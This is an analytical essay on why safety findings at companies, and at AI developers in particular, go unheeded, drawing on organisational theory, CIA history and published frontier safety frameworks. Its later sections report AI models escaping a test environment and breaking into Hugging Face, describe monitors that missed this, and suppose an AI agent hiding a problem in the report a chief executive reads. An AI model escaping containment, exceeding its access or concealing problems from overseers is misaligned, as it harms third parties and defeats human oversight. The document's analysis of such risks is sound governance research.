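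The advice about opponents probably transfers better, since a safety reviewer also needs to meet the team in person, early enough for the plan to change. But Rohrbeck and Gemünden's opponents were helping teams build a more competitive product, which the teams already wanted. Bank risk officers are a closer match because, like safety reviewers, they argue against profitable business. A proper study of safety review would have to record each objection and what managers did about it, including objections to products that went on to sell well.

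## Theory: why sound findings go unheeded, and what closeness to power costs

Many companies kept paying for monitoring units whose reports nobody used. Some sociologists think these companies often had a reason besides the reports to keep the units. Economists can offer a different explanation for ignored safety findings. Managers may understand a warning, but going ahead may still be better for the company.

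### Departments that exist to be seen

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations create departments and rules partly because outsiders expect them. Courts, investors, customers and employees share ideas about what a properly run organisation has, and one without these things looks negligent. Meyer and Rowan called these ideas myths, because people take them for granted whether or not they work in a particular case. They were trying to explain why organisations have so many departments and rules that don't govern their work. The usual view, that these exist to coordinate people, didn't fit what researchers kept finding, which was that staff broke the rules, nobody carried out the decisions, and inspections were too vague to control anything.

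Some of their examples are closely related to monitoring and safety. As research management became a profession, companies came under pressure to have research units. A No Smoking sign helps a firm avoid a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it, and a safety department can do the same. Companies also employ economists to produce analyses that perhaps no one reads, understands or believes. The analyses reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. An unread monitoring report could protect a research director in this way, and a long system card could protect an AI developer.

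Letting the department do its job properly often conflicts with getting the work done, because general rules fit particular cases badly. Close inspection would also put every inconsistency on record. So managers leave the department to its professionals and describe its goals as activities instead of results. Hospitals, for example, promise treatment rather than cures. Outsiders tend to go along, and accrediting agencies and boards often accept credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan called the resulting separation decoupling, a term that later interview studies of AI companies borrowed.

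Meyer and Rowan expected formal structure to be more decoupled from practice where results are hard to judge. An education is much harder to inspect than a car, and they put research units among the hard cases too. Technology monitoring is probably even harder to judge, since the events it predicts may be ten years away. When a safety team succeeds, the only visible result is that an accident didn't happen. Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper and differ in practice. If they were right, the fact that several AI developers have similar safety committees is weak evidence that the committees have similar influence.

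Decoupling doesn't require anyone to be cynical. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall, and they thought that staff who believe in the official purpose often make things work informally. In *Faking it or muddling through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews across 17 multinationals and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded without central coordination, the gap between policy and practice could be deliberate or unplanned. Unread safety reports therefore wouldn't prove that anyone had set up the safety team for show.

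Meyer and Rowan's paper is mostly argument and illustration. They suggested tests, such as checking whether banks lend more to firms that attach economists' projections to their plans, but didn't run them.

### Following the rules and missing the point

By 2012 organisations were under more pressure to show that they followed their own policies. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that the usual focus on policy-practice decoupling had drawn attention away from means-ends decoupling, which they considered more common and more serious. Schneckenberg and Truong describe means-ends decoupling in corporate research, where a company can follow its research policy faithfully and still not get the results it wanted.

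The invented scale company could have either kind of decoupling. It would have policy-practice decoupling if its rules required the board to discuss the monitoring report before setting the research budget, but the report was always last on the agenda and the meeting always ran out of time. It would have means-ends decoupling if the board discussed the report for an hour every year, but the company rated its monitoring unit by the number of technologies it covered, so the report gave each of sixty technologies a single paragraph, too little for the directors to decide anything.

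An invented AI developer forbids employees to use a new model until its safety committee has reviewed it. The committee meets on Thursday, but the engineers start using the model on Monday, so the company doesn't practise its policy. In an example of means-ends decoupling, the committee correctly finds that the model gives advice on poisons and orders a filter. The company installs the filter before the release, but the filter only works in English, and people get the same advice in Portuguese. The danger remains even though all four links held, from a sound finding to a changed decision.

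An outside reviewer could catch the engineers by comparing two dates, but catching the faulty filter would require knowing what it was for and trying to get past it. Bromley and Powell thought organisations monitor and evaluate such activities heavily even when it's unclear whether they work. Internal structures become more complicated, reform never ends, and resources often move away from the main goal. The same could easily happen to a safety team, with its best testers documenting existing tests instead of looking for new dangers.

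### The right to decide and the power to decide

Some advisers have a lot of influence without any right to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained this by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An adviser can have real authority if he knows much more than his boss and wants roughly the same things.

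In their model, a boss and a subordinate can choose one of at least three projects, or none. The projects look identical at first, and some are so bad that neither person would pick one at random. The boss has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. If the boss learns, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate learns, he recommends his own favourite, and she accepts it because she expects it to be better than doing nothing. If neither learns, they do nothing.

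The boss's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is a number up to 1 that measures how well his choice suits her. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect:

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

Suppose a research director has a 20% chance of learning what the projects are worth, and her monitoring specialist has a 70% chance. She will make the choice herself 20% of the time. He will in effect make it 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7), when he knows what the projects are worth and she doesn't. She can always overrule him, but she seldom knows enough to want to. If *B* is 100 and *α* is 0.6, her expected payoff is 53.6, of which 33.6 comes from accepting his advice.

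The specialists in the early central laboratories had no such influence, because they rarely had a proposal worth accepting.

Anything that stops the boss from looking into projects herself gives her subordinates more real authority. Aghion and Tirole's examples include having too many people to supervise and having to decide quickly. She partly benefits, because subordinates work harder on proposals when she is less likely to overrule them. But when she has to decide quickly, whoever makes the proposal has the advantage. A busy chief executive at an AI developer may well sign a release plan drafted by the safety team, but may also sign one drafted by the product team over the safety team's objections.

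A boss accepts advice when she prefers it to what she would otherwise do, and a safety team also can't rely on that condition. The research director would otherwise have done nothing, and a decent project was better than that. If the chief executive would otherwise go ahead with a profitable release, she may prefer to ignore advice to wait.

### A warning that is true, clear and useless

An invented example shows how much these interests can differ. A release is worth 100 to the company. If the model causes serious harm, the company loses 300 and other people lose 1,700. If *p* is the chance of harm, the company's expected gain is 100 − 300*p*, so it holds back only if *p* is above one third. With everyone's losses included, the expected gain is 100 − 2,000*p*, so the company should hold back if *p* is above 5%.

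Suppose managers assume that *p* is 2%, and the safety team shows them early on that it is 20%. The managers believe the finding but go ahead with the release because they still expect it to gain the company 40, even though the expected result for everyone together is a loss of 300. As long as the true figure is between 5% and one third, an accurate and well-delivered finding does not change their decision.

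Most technology monitoring would not involve the 1,700 in harm to others, and without that harm both thresholds in the example are one third. A manager who ignores a finding of 40% is then making a mistake by the company's own standards, and better communication is enough to correct it.

Liability, for example through lawsuits, can shift some of the outside loss to the company. If it shifts 700, the company stands to lose 1,000 and holds back when the chance of that loss is above 10%.

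| Case | Company's loss | Others' loss | Company holds back above | It should hold back above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm to others | 300 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| Harm to others, no extra liability | 300 | 1,700 | 33% | 5% |
| Liability moves 700 to the company | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 5% |

With the extra liability, the company would hold back the release after a finding of 20%, but still not after one of 8%. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. If this one could pay at most 600 before going bankrupt, it would hold back the release only for findings above about 17%.

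Safety findings can more easily lead to safeguards than stop releases. Suppose the company could halve the chance of harm by spending 10 on a filter. The filter would be worth buying whenever *p* is above about 7%, because half of *p* times 300 is more than 10. With a finding of 20%, the company would therefore install the filter even without extra liability. Its safety team could then truthfully say that management acts on its findings, even though the release would still be bad for everyone taken together, with an expected loss of 110 instead of 300.

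Managers who care about strangers will hold back at a lower risk than the example suggests, and a manager whose bonus depends on the launch may accept a higher one. The example also leaves out what customers gain from a good model. If that gain is worth another 100, the company should hold back above 10% instead of 5%. Nobody has a reliable figure for *p* when the harm is new, so managers who want to release a model can often find a reason to believe a low one.

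### Kent, Gates and the distance between analysts and power

The gap between the two thresholds could also tempt a safety tester to exaggerate. If she thinks the company should hold back if the risk is above 5%, but knows it will hold back only above one third, she could get the decision she thinks is right by reporting a 20% risk as 40%.

Sherman Kent, a historian, ran the US Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003) describes lectures he gave to intelligence analysts in the early 1970s. Kent said that what really jolts policy-makers is a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. He thought analysts seldom gave in to the temptation to offer one, and were right not to, because doing so was neither honest nor prudent.

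Kent held that a warning is complete only when the recipient hears, believes and acts on it, which is much like the last three of the four links. He could see why officials resisted, since even a minor crisis in a small country might occupy 100 officers, while issuing the warning was comparatively easy. Analysts dreaded missing something important, so they tended to warn too often. Officials knew this and discounted what they heard, and each false alarm made the next warning less believable. Kent's main remedy was more talk between analysts and officials.

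Kent was less keen on putting analysts and policy-makers in the same office. In 1946 the State Department scattered the research staff he led among its regional policy offices, and he resigned. *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* (Davis, 1992) sets out the rule he proposed three years later, that analysts should be close enough to policy-makers to get guidance but not so close that they lose their objectivity. He thought too much distance was the greater danger. He also thought good administration could deal with some of the problems of closeness, such as bosses asking trivial questions, a problem that monitoring specialists serving business units would have recognised. But he saw no solution to analysts skewing their findings to suit the boss, so he wanted a separate organisation in constant contact with its readers.

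Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist, criticised this as too detached. He wanted analysts to help political leaders directly by showing them which causes of an event the United States could influence. Kent came to favour more distance as he got older, and warned a colleague that analysts who spent time with policy officials would "begin to serve power rather than truth".

Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, thought analysts were useless unless they were "down in the trenches with the policymakers". He wanted every assessment to spell out what it meant for American policy. Experienced analysts cited Kent to resist him. In *The CIA and American Foreign Policy*, written in 1987, Gates acknowledged that policymakers put pressure on analysts. They asked carefully phrased questions, withheld information and, on rare occasions, tried to intimidate people. He wrote that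 they usually ignored intelligence they disliked, and that in 21 years he had never heard anyone call an assessment biased when they agreed with it.

An adviser who works closely with decision-makers may shade findings without being asked. War on the Rocks lists kinds of slanting identified by the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, including one in which analysts who repeatedly get bad reactions change later reports to avoid them. A safety tester on a product team could learn to do this quickly. The first time she reports a risk of 36%, her colleagues spend two weeks questioning her method. The next time she finds a 36% risk, she reports it as "about 30%". The change is small, but in the release example it moves the figure from above the company's threshold to below it.

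Gates faced this accusation when the Senate considered him for CIA director in 1991. According to The Nation's *The Evil Abstraction*, two former analysts credibly claimed that he had blocked reports challenging a hard line on the Soviet Union and promoted poor work that supported it. His defenders pointed to CIA findings that the administration had not wanted. The same article recounts that while President Reagan was asking Congress to fund new chemical weapons, the CIA reported that the Soviets were unlikely to use such weapons first in a war with NATO. Both accounts could be true, since an agency can publish some unwelcome findings and suppress others. The same worry returned after the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The foreword to the CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014) mentions the charge that intelligence had come too close to policy-makers.

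Closeness can mislead people even when nobody is pressuring them. In September 1962 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Kent later asked the government's four leading advisers on the Soviet Union what they had thought at the time, and all four said they had agreed with the estimate. Because the analysts and advisers shared the same view, nobody had much reason to look again. John McCone, the CIA's director, disagreed and was right, but he had only intuition to support his view.

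Distance from policymakers doesn't guarantee objectivity either. When Alexander Haig, then Secretary of State, said that the Soviets were behind international terrorism, CIA analysts set out to prove him wrong. Gates recalled that their early drafts left out extensive and well-documented indirect Soviet support for terrorist groups. *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong* (Brown, 2020) asks whether Kent's emphasis on academic objectivity reduced the influence of intelligence.

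The release example helps show when closeness is worth the risk. If the company bears all the harm, an adviser who works closely with managers has less reason to slant her advice and can correct their mistakes sooner. If most of the harm falls on others, informing the managers better won't help, and the adviser still faces pressure to slant her advice. She might persuade them to care more about outsiders, which is a reason to work closely with them, but she would have to do so without adopting their views.

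Sending findings to a second reader can protect an analyst from pressure to soften them. Robert Gates thought that sharing intelligence with Congress, where both parties could read it, was one of the surest guarantees of the CIA's independence. The American Interest's *It's Complicated* (2013) makes a similar case for having several intelligence agencies, because at least two sets of analysts, reporting to different cabinet secretaries, examine any important issue. An AI developer could send its safety findings to the board as well as to the head of product. The head of product would then find it harder to ask for a softer version.

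### What a veto costs

A safety team with stop authority will sometimes stop harmless releases. Suppose the company in the example develops 100 models, and 5 of them would cause harm. A test flags 4 of those 5 and 10 of the 95 harmless ones. A flagged model therefore has a 29% chance of causing harm (4 in 14). This is below one third, so managers who received the result as advice would release all 14.

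If the safety team vetoes all 14, the company gives up releases worth 1,400. The vetoes prevent losses of 8,000, but only 1,200 of that would have fallen on the company. Everyone together is better off by 6,600, while the company is worse off by 200. A company might therefore not want to grant this power, and might regret granting it. Ten of the 14 vetoes are false alarms, and since the company never releases the models, it may never find out which ten.

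A safety team with a veto could easily use it too often. Kent's analysts warned too often because they feared blame for missing something, but officials could discount their warnings, which a company can't do with a veto. If people blame the team for every harmful release and never for holding back a useful model, the team has good reason to stop anything doubtful. Blocking a useful model can also hurt people outside the company, for example if it would have helped doctors find tumours.

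The people under review may also hide things. Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate tells a boss less when their interests are far apart, because the boss could use the information to overrule him. Suppose a product team expects to get 30% of what it wants if the safety team is fully informed, and 70% if the safety team knows nothing. The product team does better by keeping quiet. A team that nobody could overrule would have less to fear from talking. The product team could also avoid running a test whose result might trigger a veto, and then it would have nothing to hide. Taking away the veto wouldn't necessarily make people open, though, since Gates saw policy-makers withhold information from analysts who had no power to stop them.

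Using the power sparingly can limit these drawbacks. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a boss who is known for stepping in only on important matters discourages her subordinates less. She can also let them start projects without approval and stop the ones that turn out badly, but stopping a project later works poorly when the harm can't be undone.

A boss who lacks information can also withhold approval until her subordinates show her evidence that rules out a bad outcome. A safety team, for example, might refuse to approve a release until it has seen the complete test records. But it needs records it can check and enough time to check them. If the product team chooses which records to hand over and delivers them a day before it needs an answer, it holds the real authority over the release, and the safety team's authority is only formal.

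## Written rules: who decides at AI developers

AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which tie safety test results to safeguards and release decisions. These frameworks are the best public evidence of who has formal authority over a release. They are weaker evidence of who decides in practice, because many of them permit a chief executive to follow the safety team's advice every time or not at all.

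OpenAI has written down who advises, who decides and who can overrule the decision. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union. This framework starts at a lower level of harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. When it came out, OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework remained the foundation, and the newer document refers readers to the older one for details of who decides on a release.

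### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Suppose OpenAI trains a model that may be able to break into well-defended computer networks. Staff first run automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model has reached a dangerous level. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model is or isn't dangerous enough to need safeguards, or ask for a slower and deeper study, perhaps by outside experts.

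If the model needs safeguards, staff write a second report covering the ways the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works, and how much risk would remain. The group can then recommend the release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

At OpenAI, the group only advises. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI states this "for the avoidance of doubt" and adds that the group can't "filibuster".

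The board is above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2025) describes as overseeing major releases, can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. But the framework doesn't require the board to approve a release beforehand, so the directors can stop one only if someone tells them in time. If the chief executive overrules the group the day before a release, the directors may not hear about the disagreement until millions of people are already using the model.

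Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives while allowing some people to stay on. They also let leadership drop a member who keeps objecting to releases without dismissing them. The group is supposed to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible advice for any safety reviewer, but it also mildly pushes the group towards the answer management would like. On the other hand, leaders are more likely to listen to people they chose.

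The group does make some decisions itself. It approves the company's descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that's unclear. The second power is useful when, for example, the product team calls a new model a minor update that needs no review. If the group rules that the framework applies, the team has to run the tests and submit the results, and there will be a record if leadership later ignores the group's advice.

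Other employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, though OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information. An engineer who reads that the group advised against a release could at least ask why it went ahead. Employees can also report suspected violations of the framework through a separate policy for raising concerns.

### Changing the rules

OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework, as it does on releases, with the group giving advice, so the people the rules are meant to restrain can also rewrite them. In the 2025 version, OpenAI stopped treating political persuasion as one of the framework's dangers and moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It also gave less priority to safety drills, in favour of continuous testing. Some of its reasons for these changes are persuasive. For example, building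 a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and materials that are very hard to get, whatever a model can explain.

The newer framework has a more formal procedure. OpenAI's legal department runs the updates, and the company must present important ones to the board's safety committee and publish the changes, with reasons, within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken a rule quietly, but the public could still learn of a weaker rule a month after it took effect.

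One clause in the older framework allows OpenAI to require weaker safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. Suppose OpenAI requires nine safeguards on a model that can help people make biological weapons, and a rival releases a similar model with four. OpenAI could then go down to five if it had rigorously confirmed what the rival did, believed that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announced it publicly. This has some logic, because a terrorist could use the rival's model instead. But the least careful company then helps set the minimum for every company with such a clause.

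The framework is strictest about models at OpenAI's "Critical" level, which could create new kinds of severe harm. It required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, it concluded that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported later that month that the company was still rewriting the framework.

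OpenAI paused part of its training, continued other work under stricter controls, and released Astra on 3 September. Whether it followed its own rule depends on what counts as "halting" development and when safeguards count as "specified", and the framework leaves both judgments to OpenAI. Someone reading the rule in 2025 could reasonably have expected a longer or more complete stop, but OpenAI had not clearly promised one.

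The rules also depend on the company keeping the staff to carry them out. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, but its written framework would look the same whether or not the team existed.

### The power to pause a run

OpenAI's rules come closest to granting stop authority during training and testing, before anyone has proposed a release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then expanded its monitoring. Automatic detectors now inspect a model's internal activity while it works and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators.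 If the investigators find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The Safety Advisory Group usually has to persuade the chief executive that a danger is worth acting on, but under this rule doubt alone is enough to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it requires takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and every false alarm that staff can't clear in half an hour interrupts a run.

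The power is still narrow. OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after the system detects something, so a model could continue for about an hour before anyone had to pause it. One of the three teams that respond is the research team, which presumably wants its run to continue. OpenAI doesn't explain who decides if the teams disagree, or who may restart the run. Nobody gets an alert if the detectors miss the problem. Gioino (2026) noted in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in showed its earlier monitoring had failed to flag what the models were doing.

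The table follows a finding through OpenAI's rules.

| Step | Who acts | Their power |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Staff, sometimes with outside experts | Report |
| Ruling on whether the framework covers a model | Safety Advisory Group, in unclear cases | Decide |
| Judging the danger and the safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Advise |
| Responding to a serious alert in training or testing | Safety, security and research teams | Pause the activity (a limited stop authority) |
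| Releasing the model | Chief executive or a person they name | Decide, with or without the group's advice |
| Reviewing the decision | Board and its safety committee | The committee can review it; the board can reverse it |
| Changing the Preparedness Framework | Leadership, after advice from the group | Decide |

### Other companies' frameworks

Many AI developers leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the published rules of twelve developers in December 2025. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They drew up 65 criteria based on established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and responds to risks, and how it governs the whole process.

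They scored each company on each criterion, giving 780 scores in all, and recorded the passages and reasoning behind each score so that readers can check it. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing rule on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The gap between the best rules and the typical ones was widest for governance, which includes who decides, who may challenge a decision and what the board oversees. The best existing rules would have earned 75%, but the median company scored 20%. These low scores are harder to excuse than the rest, because a company needs no new science to state who can stop a release, and it could copy much of the text from a competitor. By contrast, nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers, so a vague rule about measuring them may be the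 best a company can honestly write.

The researchers also looked for a senior executive whose main job is managing risk. Anthropic scored 75%. Its version of the role is the Responsible Scaling Officer, named after the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an Emirati company, each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The other companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had no such role in their frameworks.

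A named officer has some advantages over a committee. Everyone knows whom to warn, and the officer can't easily claim afterwards that someone else was responsible. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists Responsible Scaling Officers among the senior people who make the most consequential decisions, along with chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees. That suggests these officers have a stronger position than the Safety Advisory Group, but an officer can share in a decision without being able to stop it.

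If a release needs the signatures of both the risk officer and the chief executive, and the officer objects shortly before the launch, the company has to wait, change the officer's mind or replace the officer. If the officer only writes a memo and the chief executive decides, the company can launch on time despite the objection. Requiring the officer's signature gives the officer much less power than it seems to if the chief executive alone can replace the officer. If the board has to approve the replacement, the directors will hear about the dispute before the launch. OpenAI's rules don't guarantee that its directors would hear about such a dispute in time.

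Few of the frameworks would settle such a dispute. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They mostly use words like "severe" and "acceptable" instead of numbers, so a safety team can't show that a finding of 20% exceeds the limit.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Unless a company explains its revisions, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or become less willing to keep its commitments. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, as OpenAI does, and the researchers warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

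These scores have problems. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, also led the earlier paper that proposed the benchmark, so the team is partly marking companies against its own idea of good practice. That idea comes from industries that have had decades to work out their rules. The researchers acknowledge that they used judgment in scoring, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

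More importantly, a company could raise its score by hiring a better writer, while its chief executive would still face the same temptation when a rival launched first. A company with a careful chief executive but a framework with little detail would score badly, even if its safety team had stopped several releases. I expect clear rules to help somewhat, because a safety team can point to what management has already agreed to. But a framework can't show whether anyone followed those rules under pressure.

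### Models that never reach a release decision

A release is a natural moment for a safety check, but a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. This internal deployment has become a large part of how developers work. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite. These agents can run code and use the company's own systems, so they can do damage even if no customer has access to them.

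OpenAI's rules only partly cover internal deployment. The Preparedness Framework applies to important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. A model that reaches the High level in cybersecurity, one step below Critical, needs safeguards against its own unwanted behaviour before "large-scale" internal use, a term the framework doesn't define. The newer governance framework covers internal use "in some cases", where a model might get around the company's oversight.

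Some of the gap is deliberate. Testers have to switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, so the test environment has to contain the model. Gioino reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged running models without their usual safeguards in tests where the models broke into other companies' systems. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought this was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, though he didn't name one.

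A safety team that gets involved only before a release would have come too late for these break-ins, however much authority it had. OpenAI has since moved towards earlier checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument about the risks backed by evidence. OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules.

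OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out different protections for each stage: sealed-off environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse at release. This gives safety staff more chances to raise problems. It also makes it easier for the company to act on them early, because a research manager who pauses a run in its second week has less to lose than one who cancels a finished product.

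### Which decisions AI agents may take

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what happens next. AI agents now do much of the work, including writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase. They also do most of the reviewing. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of those.

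Only one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so the agents must produce roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore read about one in a million, or fewer. This may be reasonable, since no company could hire enough people to read them all, and a good filter would show reviewers the worst cases. But if the filter misses a kind of bad behaviour, reviewers won't discover it from the 50 transcripts it selects.

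AI developers have handed decisions over to AI less than any other part of their work. People still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or "a person designated by them", which on a plain reading excludes an AI agent. The framework doesn't prevent agents from running the tests, analysing the results and drafting the report that the chief executive reads.

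In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an agent that drafts the report could have real authority while a person keeps formal authority. A chief executive with an hour to read a 200-page report will probably accept its conclusion. If the agent had hidden a problem, human approval would add little protection. A product team that chooses which records to hand over creates a similar risk, but the safety team could at least interview that team's engineers separately and compare their accounts.

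Companies also have a reason to hand more reviewing and deciding to AI agents. Anthropic reports that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so each human check delays the work that follows. Pistillo and colleagues worry most about decisions with severe or hard-to-reverse effects, such as approving a costly training run, deploying a model, or weakening the oversight of other agents. They want companies to report to the American government how much reviewing and deciding they have handed over. A company's framework could also specify which decisions a person must make, and how much of the evidence that person must first check without relying on an agent's summary.

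### What the law requires

Two sets of legal rules now affect how developers organise their safety work. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from internal deployment. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

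A fine of that size is small next to what a leading model can earn, so it probably won't change many release decisions by itself. The law may also encourage companies to make vague promises, since a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than one to "pause training within one day". The better argument for the law is that a written framework lets employees, journalists and courts compare the company's actions with what it wrote.

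The European Union's AI Act creates duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm. A developer can show that it meets these duties by signing the Act's Code of Practice and giving its framework to the EU's AI Office. The code regulates a company's internal organisation more than SB 53's publication rule does. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), a company that signs must make someone responsible for checking whether its risk management is adequate, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body.

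OpenAI makes its American operating company responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI doesn't specify in either framework whether those directors could block a release in Europe that the chief executive had approved.

Neither the Californian law nor the European code gives safety staff a veto. The European code makes it harder for a board to say that nobody told it about a problem, which helps with the second of the four links, but directors who have been told may still have no reason to act.

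### Internal audit

Banks and many other large companies divide risk control among three groups, which they call lines. The people who run the business manage the risks they take. A separate risk department advises them, sets limits and challenges their decisions. Internal audit checks whether both groups follow the company's rules and reports to the board instead of to management.

At an AI developer, the engineers and product managers who build and release models run the business, and a body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does some of the work of a risk department. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on involving internal auditors. OpenAI does carry out legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk staff follow the governance framework, but these are not the same as having an independent unit that reports directly to the board.

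In 2024, AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett was among the first to argue that internal audit could cover risks that tests of individual models miss. He also expected difficulties because audits might slow releases, few auditors understand frontier AI, and staying independent is hard in a fast-moving company run by its founder.

Gomez and colleagues identified three things such a unit could audit. The first is the models themselves, for example whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect what a model really does. The second is the surrounding systems, such as monitoring and the protection of the model against theft. The third is governance, including who may decide, how staff pass a warning upwards and how managers override a control. Auditing governance costs the least and interferes least with releases. Auditing models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce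 experts and the results go out of date quickly.

A governance audit would be the most direct way to find out whether a safety team has been cut off. An auditor could take a company's last ten releases and compare the dates of the safety team's advice, the final decision and the launch. If the advice arrived after the decision in six cases, it probably has little effect on what the company releases. The auditor could also count how often managers rejected the advice and ask whether the board knew. But only an audit of the model itself would catch a safeguard that met every rule and still failed, like the filter that worked only in English.

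Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would be released between annual audits. They suggest auditing different subjects on different schedules, since a company changes its committees less often than its models. They favour having a chief audit executive inside the company, who can see the most sensitive information, and outside specialists for the rest. An internal auditor may be easier to pressure than an outside firm, but may also get to see more.

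This is a proposed design and doesn't describe a unit that a developer has tried. An internal auditor also wouldn't have stop authority, since the job is to tell the board what happened. The auditor would add access to minutes, messages and drafts from the week before a launch, which would show whether managers followed a rule when doing so was expensive. But internal auditors don't normally publish their findings, so outsiders would still depend heavily on what company insiders are willing to tell them.

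## Interviews and testimony from people inside

Researchers have interviewed staff at technology companies about whether anyone acts on their warnings. Some staff at AI developers have also spoken publicly, usually when they resigned or after the company dismissed them. The interviews are more systematic, but most interviewees worked on AI ethics, for example on whether a product treats different groups of users fairly, either before today's frontier safety teams existed or outside them. The public statements are more directly relevant because they come from staff at AI developers, but they cover only people who chose to speak.

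### Friendly colleagues and fixed launch dates

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people for their 2023 study. Most worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and four were machine learning staff who did not focus on it. The researchers asked what made responsible AI work difficult inside a company. They also attended about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics.

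Product teams were mostly friendly, but they had launch dates to meet, and their managers often hadn't set aside time for changes. Teams tended to ask for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when a serious objection would mean a delay. Ethics staff had better experiences when they joined while a product was still an idea and the team could easily change direction.

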